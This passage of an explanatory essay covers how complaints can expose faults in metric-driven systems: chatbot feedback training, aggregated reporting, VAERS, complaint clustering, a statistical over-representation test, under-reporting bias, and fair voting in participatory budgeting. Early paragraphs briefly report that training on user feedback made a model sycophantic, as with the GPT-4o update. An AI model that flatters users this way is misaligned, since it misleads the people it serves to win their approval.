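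Suppose many customers write, "I bought the last one you suggested and had to send it back." The second stage could teach the assistant to suggest something else or to apologise. The first stage would still count the sale as a success, so if the company repeated both stages every month, it would keep rewarding the assistant for such sales. The training also discards conversations in which a customer changes the subject or gives up, because they contain little that could improve a reply. But for someone checking the metric, a sudden rise in the number of customers giving up might be the most useful fact in the logs, even if those customers left without complaining, as in Hirschman's silent exit.

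Methods without a numerical reward are better suited to handling objections to a metric. A language model has no fixed list of features, so users who keep mentioning something that nobody measures can change its answers directly. However, the training follows the user's next message instead of the metric. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method raises the satisfaction of the user in the conversation. The GPT-4o update suggests that this could make a model sycophantic, because a user who writes "stop criticising my plan" has also given clear feedback. The method also can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation, and people who never talk to the model have no influence on it, even if its answers affect them.

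The developer also has to decide whether the newly trained model is good enough to release. If an AI judge that favors tidy layout makes that decision, it may reject a model that has learned from users' objections and keep one that hasn't. The developer would then have removed the wrong metric from training but still be using it to choose which model to release.

Training on complaints could even make a bad metric harder to notice. Once the city's chatbot has learned to apologise for dark lamps and reopen the jobs, fewer residents will write angry letters, and the engineer who could change the scheduler may never see one. The weights don't contain a list of objections that she could read or count. She would need the city to keep the original messages and send her copies, which none of these training methods requires.

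## Using many complaints to find a system-wide fault

Suppose the invented city does keep its residents' messages, and the engineer who could change the scheduler gets copies of the 4,000 that arrived last year. One letter about a lamp that is still dark after its job was closed may only mean that one crew was careless. Forty such letters from all over the city are hard to explain that way. But if all forty come from a neighbourhood where people write to the city about everything, the number may reflect that habit more than a fault in the scheduler. The engineer has to decide which letters concern the same problem, and she needs a rough idea of how many to expect if nothing is unusual.

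### Aggregated individual reporting

To find system-wide faults, Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting", in which people affected by one particular system report what happened to them. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive to work out how the system behaves, and acts if the combined reports meet some condition, such as one kind of harm turning up unusually often.

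Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for an AI system that meets their definition and is in mainstream use. The best-known public databases of AI incidents don't meet the definition because they mostly collect news stories about any AI system. Bug bounties usually don't either, because they tend to deal with each bug separately.

Posts about the GPT-4o update did something similar informally, with likes and reposts in place of a count. Around the same time, Reddit users described people who had developed spiritual delusions during long exchanges with ChatGPT, but OpenAI made no comparable public response. Dai and colleagues speculate that this was partly because Reddit presents individual stories and does less to show how common a problem is. They acknowledge that the delusions were probably also harder to fix, and one pair of cases isn't enough to tell how much the platform mattered.

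The scheme's effect depends heavily on who runs it. A developer knows when it changed the system and can fix what it finds, but it can also define the scheme narrowly or ignore the results. A customer, such as a hospital that has bought software to write up appointments, can't rewrite the product, but it can press the supplier and tell its doctors when not to rely on the software. An outside body such as a charity sees little beyond the reports and relies on the media and the courts for its power.

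Outsiders have had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla used a browser extension to collect YouTube recommendations that people regretted watching, and found that non-English speakers fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, has directly affected legislation. Funding is a constant problem, and a similar tool, UberCheats, no longer exists. The invented city might do best to give the job to its auditor, who can see the repair records but isn't judged by them.

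### Answering complaints and looking for patterns

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two US federal health agencies run together, shows how much depends on what happens after a complaint arrives. It takes reports from patients, health workers and manufacturers. Its staff don't treat a single report as proof. They look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and then investigate.

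The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also keeps a large database of complaints, but it passes each one to the bank or lender, which has to respond. Dai and colleagues say that, as far as they know, insights from this database have not led to further enforcement or legislation. Academic researchers have found worrying trends in the same complaints, so combining them can reveal patterns.

Most city repair lines resemble the finance database. A complaint that a streetlight is still dark goes back to the dispatcher, who may send another crew, but the city learns nothing about its scheduler. Australia's welfare agency did much the same when it reduced individual Robodebt debts but kept the method that had produced them.

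Still, most people who complain want a reply. VAERS may protect future patients, but it doesn't treat the person who reported, and a city that only looked for patterns would probably receive fewer letters. The city could easily both reply and look for patterns by sending each complaint to the dispatcher and a copy to the auditor.

### Grouping written complaints by theme

Complaints about the same fault are hard to count because people seldom describe it in the same words. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, built a tool called Deblinder to help with this. They trained a model to tell whether people in photographs were wearing glasses, and it was right more than 99% of the time. They paid online workers to look at its mistakes and write a sentence about why it had failed, which produced 163 reports. Software picked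 out key phrases and arranged them on a map, with frequent phrases in larger type and similar meanings close together, such as "frames" near "glasses" and "helmet" near "hat".

Ten people with experience in machine learning used the map to look for the model's weaknesses. Seven named thin, clear or missing rims as a weakness, and five named dark lenses. Only one suggested that the model was confusing eyebrows with frames, and one mentioned shadows over the eyes. The researchers had asked each person for just two or three ideas, which favoured the obvious ones.

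The researchers retrained the model with about 670 extra photographs, many of them showing common themes from the reports, such as clear glasses or covered faces. At nearly every training-set size, this model did better than one retrained with a similar number of ordinary photographs. But Cabrera and colleagues warn that a popular explanation can be wrong. Reports describe only failures, so the model may be right about most people with clear glasses. Or the failures may have a different cause that no report mentioned, such as everyone in those photographs wearing their glasses low on the nose.

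Language models now do some of this sorting. Anthropic's Clio groups chat transcripts by similarity, then uses the company's model, Claude, to label each group. Clio analyzes chats in general, not only complaints, but the city could use the same technique on its 4,000 letters.

Clio could lose a reason that only one person gave, because it uses k-means clustering, which puts every text into one of a fixed number of groups, however poorly it fits. Suppose 300 people write that a lamp is out, and one writes that the crew had no lift and closed the job anyway. That person's letter would probably end up with the other 300 under "lamp outages", although it is the only one that explains them.

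Clustering can also separate complaints that stem from the same fault. An unlit streetlight and an unfilled pothole may both be jobs that the city closed too soon, but software that groups letters by subject would put one under lighting and the other under roads. A language model could instead sort letters by whether they contradict the city's records, which would work well, but somebody would first have to think of checking for that.

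An easy precaution is to have a person read the letters that fit their groups worst, along with a random sample of the rest. Most of the poorly fitting letters will be of no use. But one good letter could justify a day of reading, because an engineer who can check a claim in the repair records doesn't need forty people to make it.

### The over-representation test

Once the engineer has a theme, she needs something to compare its count with. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares a group's share of the complaints with its share of the population. If the 12% of the city's residents who live on streets with tall lamps send 21% of the complaints about unfinished repairs, they are over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

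Let μ be a group's share of complaints, μ⁰ its share of the population, and β a factor that the city chooses. For each group, the test weighs two hypotheses:

H₀: μ < βμ⁰  and  H₁: μ > βμ⁰.

If the evidence against H₀ is strong enough, the test flags the group. This shows that the group is over-represented among complaints, but the group may simply complain more readily. To allow for that, let ρ be the number of complaints, justified or not, per person harmed in the whole population, and let ρ_G be the same figure for the group. The group's relative risk is its rate of harm divided by the average rate, and it follows from Bayes' rule that

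relative risk = (μ/μ⁰) ÷ (ρ_G/ρ).

If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, then a group that is over-represented by a factor of at least β has a relative risk of at least β/b. For example, if β is 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25% (b = 1.25), the relative risk is at least 1.4.

Counting people gives the same answer. If 1,000 of 100,000 residents have had a repair closed too soon, and residents send 500 complaints, that is half a complaint per person harmed. The 12,000 residents with tall lamps sent 105 of those complaints. Even if they over-report by 25%, they send 0.625 complaints per person harmed, so at least 168 of them must have been harmed, which is 1.4% of the group, compared with 1% of the city.

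#### Checking the count as complaints arrive

A city that checks its figures every week will eventually see a high one by chance. One version of the test accounts for this with a series of imaginary bets. The engineer starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the next complaint will come from a street with tall lamps. She multiplies her stake by 1.79 if it does and by 0.79 if it doesn't, then bets again on the next complaint. If these streets truly account for 21% of complaints, the bets break even on average, so a large stake is evidence that their share is higher.

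If she is watching 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm, she flags a group when its stake reaches 29/0.1, or 290. With a true share of 35%, that would take about 110 complaints. (The real test also adjusts the size of its bets as it goes along.)

#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai, Gradu and colleagues ran the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set β at 2. The betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports. Two other versions needed 34 and 69 reports. The betting version took longer to flag boys aged 12 to 17, needing 241 reports, partly because those under 16 could not get the vaccine until May. Researchers originally confirmed the risk to young men in later studies that used more data.

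This is an impressive result, but the researchers knew which word to search for. Doctors had already published case studies of myocarditis in early 2021, and without those studies nobody would have had a particular reason to count it.

The mortgage experiment was harder. It used 183,000 refused applications to three large American lenders in 2019 and counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had filed reports about these refusals, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways. The table gives averages for the betting version, which tracked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The true relative risk is for the first group it flagged.

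| Who reports a refusal | Reports needed, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports needed, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test correctly identified groups that lenders had refused more often than average, even when most reports came from people with weak applications. A modest increase in β made the test 11 to 26 times slower. It also finds a large group sooner than a small one that suffers equally, so patients with a rare disease might never send enough reports for it to detect a problem. The charity that objected to the British liver score didn't need hundreds of reports, because anyone could check its argument with arithmetic.

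The test also misses harm that falls on everyone equally. If crews close every kind of job too soon at the same rate, no group will be over-represented. VAERS avoids this by also comparing the number of reports with a normal level. The engineer can do the same if she has complaint counts from before the scheduler was in use. She can also group complaints by type of job instead of type of person, which would show the problem with tall lamps directly if the city records their height.

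### Unequal reporting

Calculating relative risk requires b, which can't be determined from complaints alone. If residents with tall lamps send twice as many complaints per person harmed as the average, b is 2. Being over-represented by a factor of 1.75 then guarantees a relative risk of only 0.875, so they may be better off than everyone else. A district that suffers 1.75 times the average harm but reports it half as readily would send fewer complaints than its share of the population, and the test would miss it.

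The mortgage experiment includes a clear failure of this sort. When mostly people with poor finances reported, some groups sent up to 2.7 times as many reports per person harmed as the average. The fastest version of the test, with β at 1.6, raised an alarm after 271 reports on average. The groups it flagged had an average relative risk of 1.05, so they had hardly been treated worse than anyone else. This was the worst result in the experiment. The betting version found groups with a relative risk of 1.71 under the same conditions. A slower test can therefore help, but it can't guarantee that the flagged groups have a high relative risk when b is that large.

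Differences of this size are realistic. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied reports about street trees in New York and about roads and water in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as fast as others, even after allowing for the type of problem. The paper estimates that the first report of a hazardous tree would take 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For root damage to sewers or pavements, the figures were 111 and 221 days. In New York, reporting was faster where more residents were white or had degrees, and where incomes were higher.

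These delays add to the city's own. New York dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within about 2 days of their occurrence in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens. A scheduler that measures time from the first report would miss the part of that gap that arises before anyone complains.

People who speak at public meetings also differ from their neighbours. Einstein, Palmer and Glick (*Who Participates in Local Government?*, 2019) matched speakers at housing meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns to voter rolls. Speakers were more likely to be older, male, homeowners and longtime residents. Almost two-thirds opposed new housing, a much larger share than among the general public. Einstein and colleagues point out that a new building's burdens fall on the people next door, while its benefits are spread thinly over many people. They also note that some of its future residents still live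 in another town and have no local representative to complain to.

Making participation easier may not correct this. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 Californian cities and found a similar skew by age, sex, race and home ownership. When cities stopped letting people speak remotely, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers didn't clearly change. A simpler complaint form might likewise bring the invented city more letters from the same sort of people.

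When the people who complain aren't representative, the number of complaints is distorted more than any single reason is. If a retired homeowner writes that a crew marked a repair as finished while the lamp was still dark, the engineer can check this as easily as if a young tenant had written it. But if only retired homeowners write in, she will miss any reason that only a young tenant would have thought of.

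### What other data can repair

Liu and colleagues found a way to estimate how quickly people report problems, without needing an outside record of when the problems began. They use the rate at which duplicate reports arrive after the first report of a problem. Suppose the city receives first reports about three fallen branches, and inspectors arrive 10, 20 and 30 days later. During those waits, the city receives two, zero and one duplicate reports. That is three duplicates in a total of 60 days, or one every 20 days. If people report at a steady rate, the first report should also have come about 20 days after the branch fell, on average.

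The method needs several people to notice the same problem and report it independently. It works for a fallen branch but not for bed bugs in a flat, and it wouldn't work for most complaints about a chatbot or a refused loan, since only one person sees the problem. False closures would also cause trouble, because if the city files a second report about a dark lamp as a new job, that report is no longer counted as a duplicate.

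Private harms need a different kind of comparison, such as one used in vaccine research. Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, used health records of people vaccinated against swine flu in 2009 and 2010. They chose 93 conditions that nobody believes the vaccine causes, such as a bruised toe. A sound method should raise a false alarm for about 5% of these. One common method, which compares vaccinated people with patients from the year before, did so for 28%. Correcting for repeated checks reduced this to 18.3%. Also correcting for the method's bias, which the researchers estimated from the other unrelated conditions, reduced it to 5.4%.

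These were medical records, not voluntary reports, but the city could use the same idea. The scheduler has no effect on barking dogs, so if residents with tall lamps make up 12% of the population and send 18% of the complaints about dogs, they probably over-report by a factor of about 1.5. Their over-representation of 1.75 in complaints about repairs would then suggest a relative risk of only about 1.2. People may not report dogs and lamps in the same way, so the city should compare several unrelated subjects. In simulations by Schuemie and colleagues, the correction also often made the test miss more real effects.

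Inspecting closed jobs at random would be better than either method because it doesn't depend on anyone complaining, but it costs more. New York's parks department was considering a cheaper version, which would add inspections in the areas where people report least.

### Tracing complaints to faulty training data

A pattern of complaints shows that something is wrong but not where the fault is. If the system learns from examples, some of those examples may be wrong. *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0* (Wu, Flokas and colleagues, 2020) describes Rain, a program designed to find them. Rain requires each complaint to be a formal statement about a result, such as "this total should be 50", so someone would first have to translate a resident's letter into this form.

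Rain looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would make the complaint go away. Testing every possible set would mean retraining the model too many times to be practical. Rain instead uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how the model's output would change if a given example were left out of training. It removes the examples that seem to contribute most to the complaint, retrains the model and repeats.

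In one experiment, the researchers relabelled a tenth of the 1s as 7s in a set of handwritten digit images, then gave Rain a single complaint stating how many 1s the model should have counted in a separate set. Rain found the mislabelled images almost perfectly, scoring close to 1. A simpler method that used complaints about individual images needed more than 200 of them to reach 0.87. One person who knows that a total is wrong can therefore be more useful than hundreds who each report one mistake. Rain did much worse on spam detection, scoring 0.12 and 0.40 in two tests.

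Rain still worked fairly well when a complaint gave the wrong total, as long as it correctly said whether the model's count was too high or too low. If the true count was higher than the model's and the complaint said the count should be lower, Rain searched for the wrong examples and did badly.

Rain would do little to help with the dark streetlamp because it looks for mislabeled training records, and the city's record that a crew closed the job on Tuesday is correct.

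## Complaints in participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside money, and residents propose ways to spend it and vote on the proposals. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1989, and *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2024) reports more than 11,000 cases worldwide. Many of the projects are small, such as playgrounds, benches and cycle lanes. Somebody has to go and look at a streetlamp to check a complaint that it is dark, but in a participatory budget the city already has a record of every vote and price, so anyone with a calculator can check one kind of objection to the result.

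### An objection to the result with the most votes

Most cities fund projects in order from most votes to fewest, skipping any that cost more than the money left. This procedure is a simple optimiser whose metric is the total number of votes for the funded projects. It isn't a perfect optimiser, because a project that takes the whole budget with 60 votes will beat five cheap ones with 50 votes each, although the five together would score 250.

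Suppose a city with 100 voters has 100,000 to spend and every project costs 20,000, so it can afford five. Sixty voters approve the same five projects, and the other forty approve two others. Under the usual rule, the city funds the five projects that the sixty approved, for a score of 5 × 60 = 300.

The forty write to the city: "We are 40% of the voters, and 40% of the money would have paid for both of our projects. You funded neither." They want the city to fund three of the sixty's projects and both of theirs. That would score 3 × 60 + 2 × 40 = 260, compared with 300 for the current result, so an official who judges results by votes would consider their proposal worse. Higher turnout wouldn't change the ranking. If 10,000 people voted in the same proportions, the current result would score 30,000 and the proposal 26,000.

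Something similar happened in Ursynów, a district of Warsaw, where one project, a support centre for disabled people, took all the money in the first participatory budget. It won after a broad campaign in which councillors and the district authorities took part. *W starciu z budżetem partycypacyjnym. Praktyka tworzenia i wdrażania* (Bigoszewski, 2017), a local government official's account of the district's experience, calls the centre necessary but argues that the city should have paid for it in some other way.

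Many cities try to prevent such results by dividing the money between districts in advance. This works if the sixty and the forty live in different places. But *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) points out that parents who want one large playground may live all over the city, and a cycle trail may cross four districts. Separate district elections split the votes for such projects. A district boundary, like a tick box on a complaint form, helps only with a division that someone anticipated.

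### The method of equal shares

Peters and his co-authors proposed a different way to count, which they first called Rule X and later renamed in *The Method of Equal Shares for Participatory Budgeting*. It works like this:

1. The city divides the budget equally among the voters, on paper. In the example, each gets 1,000.
2. For each project, the city splits the cost as evenly as possible among the people who voted for it. Anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever they have left, and the others make up the difference.
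3. The city funds the project for which the largest individual payment is smallest, and deducts the payments.
4. It repeats this until no remaining project has supporters who can pay for it.

Each project backed by the sixty would cost them 333.33 each, while each project backed by the forty would cost them 500 each. The city therefore funds the sixty's projects first, and after three of them the sixty have no money left. The forty still have 1,000 each, which pays for their two projects.

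Written as a formula, if project p costs c(p) and supporter i has bᵢ left, the city finds the amount ρ for which

Σ min(bᵢ, ρ) = c(p),

adding over everyone who voted for p. It then funds the project with the lowest ρ. In an example from *Explanation of the Method of Equal Shares*, three of a project's five supporters have only €10 left. If the project costs €60, those three pay €10 each and the other two pay €15 each.

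The method can leave money unspent, because the supporters of each remaining project may have slightly too little left in their shares to fund it. Cities then need a second step to spend the rest, such as running the count again with slightly larger shares.

#### Why a better score isn't enough

A city might prefer to answer the forty's complaint with a better score. In 1895 the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele suggested counting a voter's first successful choice as 1, the second as ½, the third as ⅓ and so on. Under this rule the sixty's five projects score 137 and the three-and-two result scores 170, so the forty would get the result they prefer.

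Peters and colleagues show that Thiele's score fails once prices differ. They imagine two towns, each with $90,000 to spend. In both, 60,000 residents want the same three projects and 30,000 want a different one. Each town can afford either the larger group's three projects, or two of them and the smaller group's one. In the first town, the larger group's projects cost $20,000 each, so its two-thirds of the money would pay for all three. In the second, they cost $30,000 each, so its share would pay for only two. Thiele's score is the same in both towns and favours funding two of the larger group's projects and the smaller group's one. In the first town, this unfairly denies the larger group a third project that its share would cover.

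The same problem affects every rule that considers only people's preferences and which combinations of projects the city can afford. To be proportional, a rule must also compare each project's price with its supporters' share of the money. That comparison was the missing feature, and the forty stated it plainly in their letter.

### The general form of the objection

The forty's letter follows a pattern that anyone can reuse. Let n be the number of voters and B the budget. A group S has an objection if it can name a set of projects T such that

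- everyone in S voted for everything in T,
- the cost of T is at most (|S|/n) × B, and
- every member of S voted for fewer than |T| of the funded projects.

Here S is the forty voters and T is their two projects, which together cost exactly 40% of the budget. None of the forty voted for any of the winners. A group like this is cohesive, meaning that its members all support the same projects and are numerous enough to claim a share of the budget. If no group can make such an objection, the result satisfies extended justified representation. Peters and colleagues prove that the method of equal shares always satisfies it when people vote by approving projects. Roughly, this is because the group holds its own share of the money, which others can't spend.

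If 39 of the 100 voters had wanted the two projects instead of 40, their share would have been 39,000, and they could have claimed only one. The condition also requires only one member of the group to be satisfied. That makes no difference to the forty, who all voted the same way, but in a group whose votes differed, some members could end up with nothing and would have to form a smaller group with a smaller claim.

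A stricter condition, the core, also covers groups whose members disagree about the details. Each member only has to prefer T to the actual result. With approval votes, this means the member voted for more of the projects in T than of those the city funded. Cyclists could object together under the core even if none of them wanted every section of a trail. But a city might be unable to meet this condition. When voters can say how much they value each project, every possible result in some elections leaves some group with a valid objection. For approval votes, Peters and colleagues called the question of whether a result in the core always exists "the most tantalizing open problem" in their field.

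Checking such an objection takes four steps: count the group, add up the prices, work out the group's share, and compare its votes with the list of winners. It doesn't matter whether the person complaining is honest or has a grudge against the council. The city has to publish the ballots without names, which many cities already do. Finding an objection can be much harder than checking one, since 100 voters can form about 10³⁰ groups. A parent who complains that parents across the city got nothing saves the city most of that search.

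The calculation assumes that every voter has an equal claim on the money. Someone who thinks that only the total number of satisfied wishes matters could accept the arithmetic and still fund the five projects that the sixty support. The dispute would then be a moral one about how much numbers should count.

*Harm Ratio* (Ebadian, Freeman and Shah, 2024) gives a test for one person's complaint that the result favours somebody else. The complaint is justified if another result would more than double that person's benefit while making at most one other person worse off. The test would miss the forty's objection, because replacing any funded project would disappoint sixty people, but the paper's version for groups would catch it.

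### Aarau and the wild bees

In 2023 the Swiss town of Aarau let residents decide how to spend 50,000 francs and counted the votes with the method of equal shares. According to Stadt Aarau's *Abschlussbericht zur Stadtidee 2023* (2024), this was the method's first use in Switzerland. Residents suggested 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter had 10 points to divide among at least three projects.

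Equal shares funded 17 projects. In *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) calculated from the same ballots that the usual rule would have funded 7. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, the usual rule would have chosen only projects for the whole city or its central district, whereas the 17 winners came from every district.

One of the losers was "Wild bees' paradise", the third most popular project of all. About 34% of voters had given it points, but it would have taken 40% of the budget. Its supporters' shares came to about 16,800 francs and the project cost about 20,000, so they couldn't have paid for it even if they had wanted nothing else. They had reason to be disappointed, but not a proportionality objection of the type the forty made. Two Polish towns that used the method in the same year each lost their second most popular project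 in a similar way:

| Town | Funded under equal shares | Funded under the usual rule | Support for the popular loser | Its share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarau | 17 of 33 | 7 | 34% | 40% |
| Świecie | 17 of 22 | 9 | 24% | 37% |
| Wieliczka | 30 of 64 | 23 | 9% | 10% |

The figures for the usual rule are hypothetical. If Aarau had announced that rule in advance, people would probably have proposed and supported different projects.

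Pournaras and colleagues surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred equal shares rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it the fairer method rose from 45% to 89%. Most people who had supported the bees also took this view, although support for the bees was more common among those who moved the other way. But only 41% of voters called it fair that the method tends not to fund popular, expensive projects. People seem to have liked the result more than the principle behind it. The researchers had helped the city design the process and are openly enthusiastic about it, so a survey by another team would be useful.

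Equal shares may create a different problem by favouring cheaper projects. Maharjan and colleagues applied both rules to the ballots from 345 past elections. Under equal shares, public space's share of spending fell by an average of 7 percentage points, urban greenery's by 6 and public transit's by 5, while welfare, education and culture gained. The areas that gained had been under-represented, so some of the change was a correction. But a resident could reasonably object that the new rule makes it harder to fund one big park that nearly everybody would use a little, and officials would have to treat that as a question about the new metric.

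### Telling proposers why they lost

People who spend weeks on a proposal and lose may complain that the count makes no sense. In Aarau, only 53% of voters said they understood how the method of equal shares picks the winners. *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) suggests that cities give each losing proposer an "information package" describing the smallest changes that would have led to a win.

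Their example has ten voters and a budget of 10. Under the usual rule, the city funds project a, which costs 7 and has six votes. It then can't afford project b, which costs 4 and has four votes, so it spends the last 3 on project c. From the package, b's proposer would learn that b would have won if it had cost one unit less or received two or three more votes.

Under equal shares, the number of extra votes a losing project needed depends on who casts them. A new supporter who has already spent her share on something else doesn't help. Boehmer and colleagues therefore calculate how many extra votes would be enough if they came from the best-placed people, how many would be enough whoever cast them, and how many would give an even chance of winning if they came from random voters. They also calculate how many of the project's supporters would have had to give up their other choices for it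 to win. *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2026) adds the number of rival projects the city would have had to remove from the ballot, a measure that doesn't depend on anything the proposer did. If removing one particular rival makes a win much more likely, the proposer knows she lost to that project.

These measures should help people write better proposals, but they all treat the counting rule as fixed. Project b's four supporters made up 40% of the voters, and b cost exactly 40% of the budget, yet none of the four had voted for a funded project. So b's proposer had a valid objection to the rule, but the advice in the package would have been to find a cheaper supplier. A city could easily add a line to the package stating whether the project's supporters could have paid for it from their share of the budget.

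*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025), a system for awarding cultural grants, issues a "voting receipt" for each decision to fund a project. Receipts like these could make the count easier to follow, but the people most likely to complain are those whose projects the committee didn't fund.

### Appeals in Polish cities

Officials check proposals before the ballot and reject many of them. Polish law gives proposers a right to appeal against a rejection. A 2018 act made participatory budgets compulsory in the 66 cities that have the legal rights of a district, which must allocate at least 0.5% of their expenditure to these budgets. Lotko and Zawadzka-Pąk (2023) explain in *The Right to Participate in the Consultations on the Participatory Budget* that each council must set rules for judging whether a project is legal and technically feasible, and a procedure for these appeals.

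Warsaw's 2018 timetable left about two and a half weeks in May for appeals and second checks, before the vote in late June. Sudolska-Bytof and Janiak write in *Warsaw Participatory Budget* that the city's officials could consider only formal requirements and cost, and could not reject an idea for being bad. They also mention 25 projects that young people submitted in the third year with a charity's support. Twelve passed the checks and six won, so more of the projects failed the checks than lost the vote, although first-time proposers may be unusually likely to make mistakes on the form.

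Bigoszewski describes some of the appeals from the official's side. One concerned a cycle path on land where the state was about to build a bypass. Officials tried to reject it as a waste of money, and the proposer pointed out in the appeal that the rulebook didn't list this as a ground for rejection. Other proposers argued that officials had failed to help them prepare a proper application. When officials did suggest changes, some proposers accused them of meddling. The district had received nearly 200 proposals, and staff had two weeks to assess them on top of their usual work.

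Bigoszewski calls this account subjective, and a proposer would no doubt tell it differently. Such stories also can't show how often appeals succeed. To show that, a city would need to publish the number of appeals, with the reason and decision for each. The reasons would be useful even when an appeal fails. If officials keep losing arguments about land that the city has already promised for something else, the rulebook probably lacks a rule about such land.

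Warsaw required projects to be open to the public, but nobody had defined what that meant, and the same kind of project could pass in one district and fail in another. Ursynów's team at first defined this as three hours of access a week. Warsaw later changed its rules so that each district had to publish its definition before people submitted ideas.

### Neighbours who don't want the winning project

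Polish law requires an appeal for people whose project the city has refused to put to a vote, but not for neighbours who think the city should have refused a project. After the vote, the council cannot remove or substantially change a winning project, so a neighbour who first hears of a playground when construction starts has missed the best moment to object.

An ordinary ballot doesn't help these neighbours much, because leaving a box empty can mean either "I don't mind" or "please don't". In Ursynów, cyclists won funding for lanes that removed dozens of scarce parking spaces. Bigoszewski believes the lanes had more opponents than supporters, but this is only an impression, since the ballot had no way to record opposition. Another resident proposed bookcases in every primary school so that children could swap books. Seven schools said they didn't want them, for reasons such as lack of room.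 The proposer replied that the schools' opinion wasn't binding under the rules.

The form accepted only requests to build, so some residents used proposals to ask the city not to build something. One suggested a recreation area in a remote spot with no access road, only because they feared that somebody would again propose a motorcycle track there. Another proposed a cycling park with a title ending in "instead of new buildings" and told officials that this ending was the more important half.

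#### Votes against a project

Cities could let people vote against projects as well as for them, as Madrid has done. According to Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, the only participatory budget in Poland to allow this was in the town of Sopot, which ranked projects by net approval (votes for minus votes against). They also mention a large Warsaw housing estate where residents protested against a playground that had won an ordinary vote. If people had been able to vote against the playground, it might not have won.

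Net approval can stop an unpopular project, but it is no fairer to minorities. In the example with 100 voters, suppose the minority of 40 vote against one of the majority's projects because it would bring a noisy sports pitch to their street. Its score drops from 60 to 20. The city then funds the majority's other four projects and one of the minority's, so the minority still gets less than its share.

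It also rewards people for voting against things they don't mind. If the forty vote against all five of the sixty's projects, each of those scores 20 and the forty's own two score 40 each, so the city funds the forty's two and three of the sixty's. The forty have got their fair share by pretending to dislike everything else. If the sixty retaliate by voting against the forty's two projects, those two drop to −20 and the city funds the sixty's five again. An official then can't tell from the count whether anybody is worried about noise or all the votes against the pitch are tactical.

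Kraiczy and colleagues study fairer rules and find that what counts as fair depends on what a vote against something means. Suppose there are ten places to fill, 60 voters support one set of candidates and 40 support another, and the 40 also block some candidates they dislike. On one view, blocking a candidate is worth as much to them as electing one, so they have already used some of their influence and may deserve fewer than four places. On the other view, they should still get four. The paper implements the second view with a "virtual tax", by which opponents raise the price that a candidate's supporters have to pay.

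*Proportionality in Committee Selection with Negative Feelings* (Talmon and Page, 2021) shows with a small example that some attractive promises can't always be kept. If two voters both like one of the two candidates and dislike the other, and there are two places to fill, they get someone they dislike under any rule. A city can avoid this by leaving money unspent.

### What ballots and prices leave out

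The proportionality test would have upheld the forty's objection and rejected the bee supporters' using only the record of who voted for what and what each project costs. It would not detect that a pitch included in a fair result keeps a street awake, because the noise changes neither the votes nor the costs. Residents could register their discontent by voting against the pitch, but they would need a letter to explain that the trouble is the floodlights after ten o'clock, which the city might fix without cancelling the pitch.

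Votes contain some information about whether a project is good. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each project has a hidden quality and that each voter gets a separate, unreliable hint about it. If all projects cost the same and better ones tend to make a better impression, then with enough voters both the usual rule and a version of equal shares almost certainly find the best set. Differences in cost weaken this result. If the most expensive project costs twice as much as the cheapest, no rule can guarantee more than two-thirds of the best possible total, and if costs can vary without limit, no rule can guarantee more than half.

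The errors in this model cancel out because voters make them independently. In Ursynów, many voters could have made the same mistake because some projects had misleading names. "Water playground in the park" was a pond with no water treatment and toys such as a barrel. "Safe route to school" meant removing the parking spaces in front of the school. Anyone who voted on the title alone was misled in the same way, so more votes would not have corrected the mistake, but one resident who had read the description could have corrected it in a sentence.

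Counting votes can also fail to reveal that a project isn't feasible. By the end of 2024, Aarau had completed 9 of its 17 projects and allowed more time for another 5, while 3 had proved impossible, mainly for practical or budget reasons. Two of those three would also have won under the usual rule, so using that rule instead would not have avoided most of these failures.

A wrong cost estimate does more damage because the fairness test uses the estimate. If one of the sixty's three projects turns out to cost 60,000 instead of 20,000, the sixty have claimed 100,000 worth of projects with 60,000 of imaginary money, and the city is 40,000 short. Equal shares could make such errors more common, since a cheaper project needs fewer votes and proposers know it. Bigoszewski reports that proposers in Warsaw already pressed for low estimates to improve their chances, then asked for more expensive materials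 once they had won.

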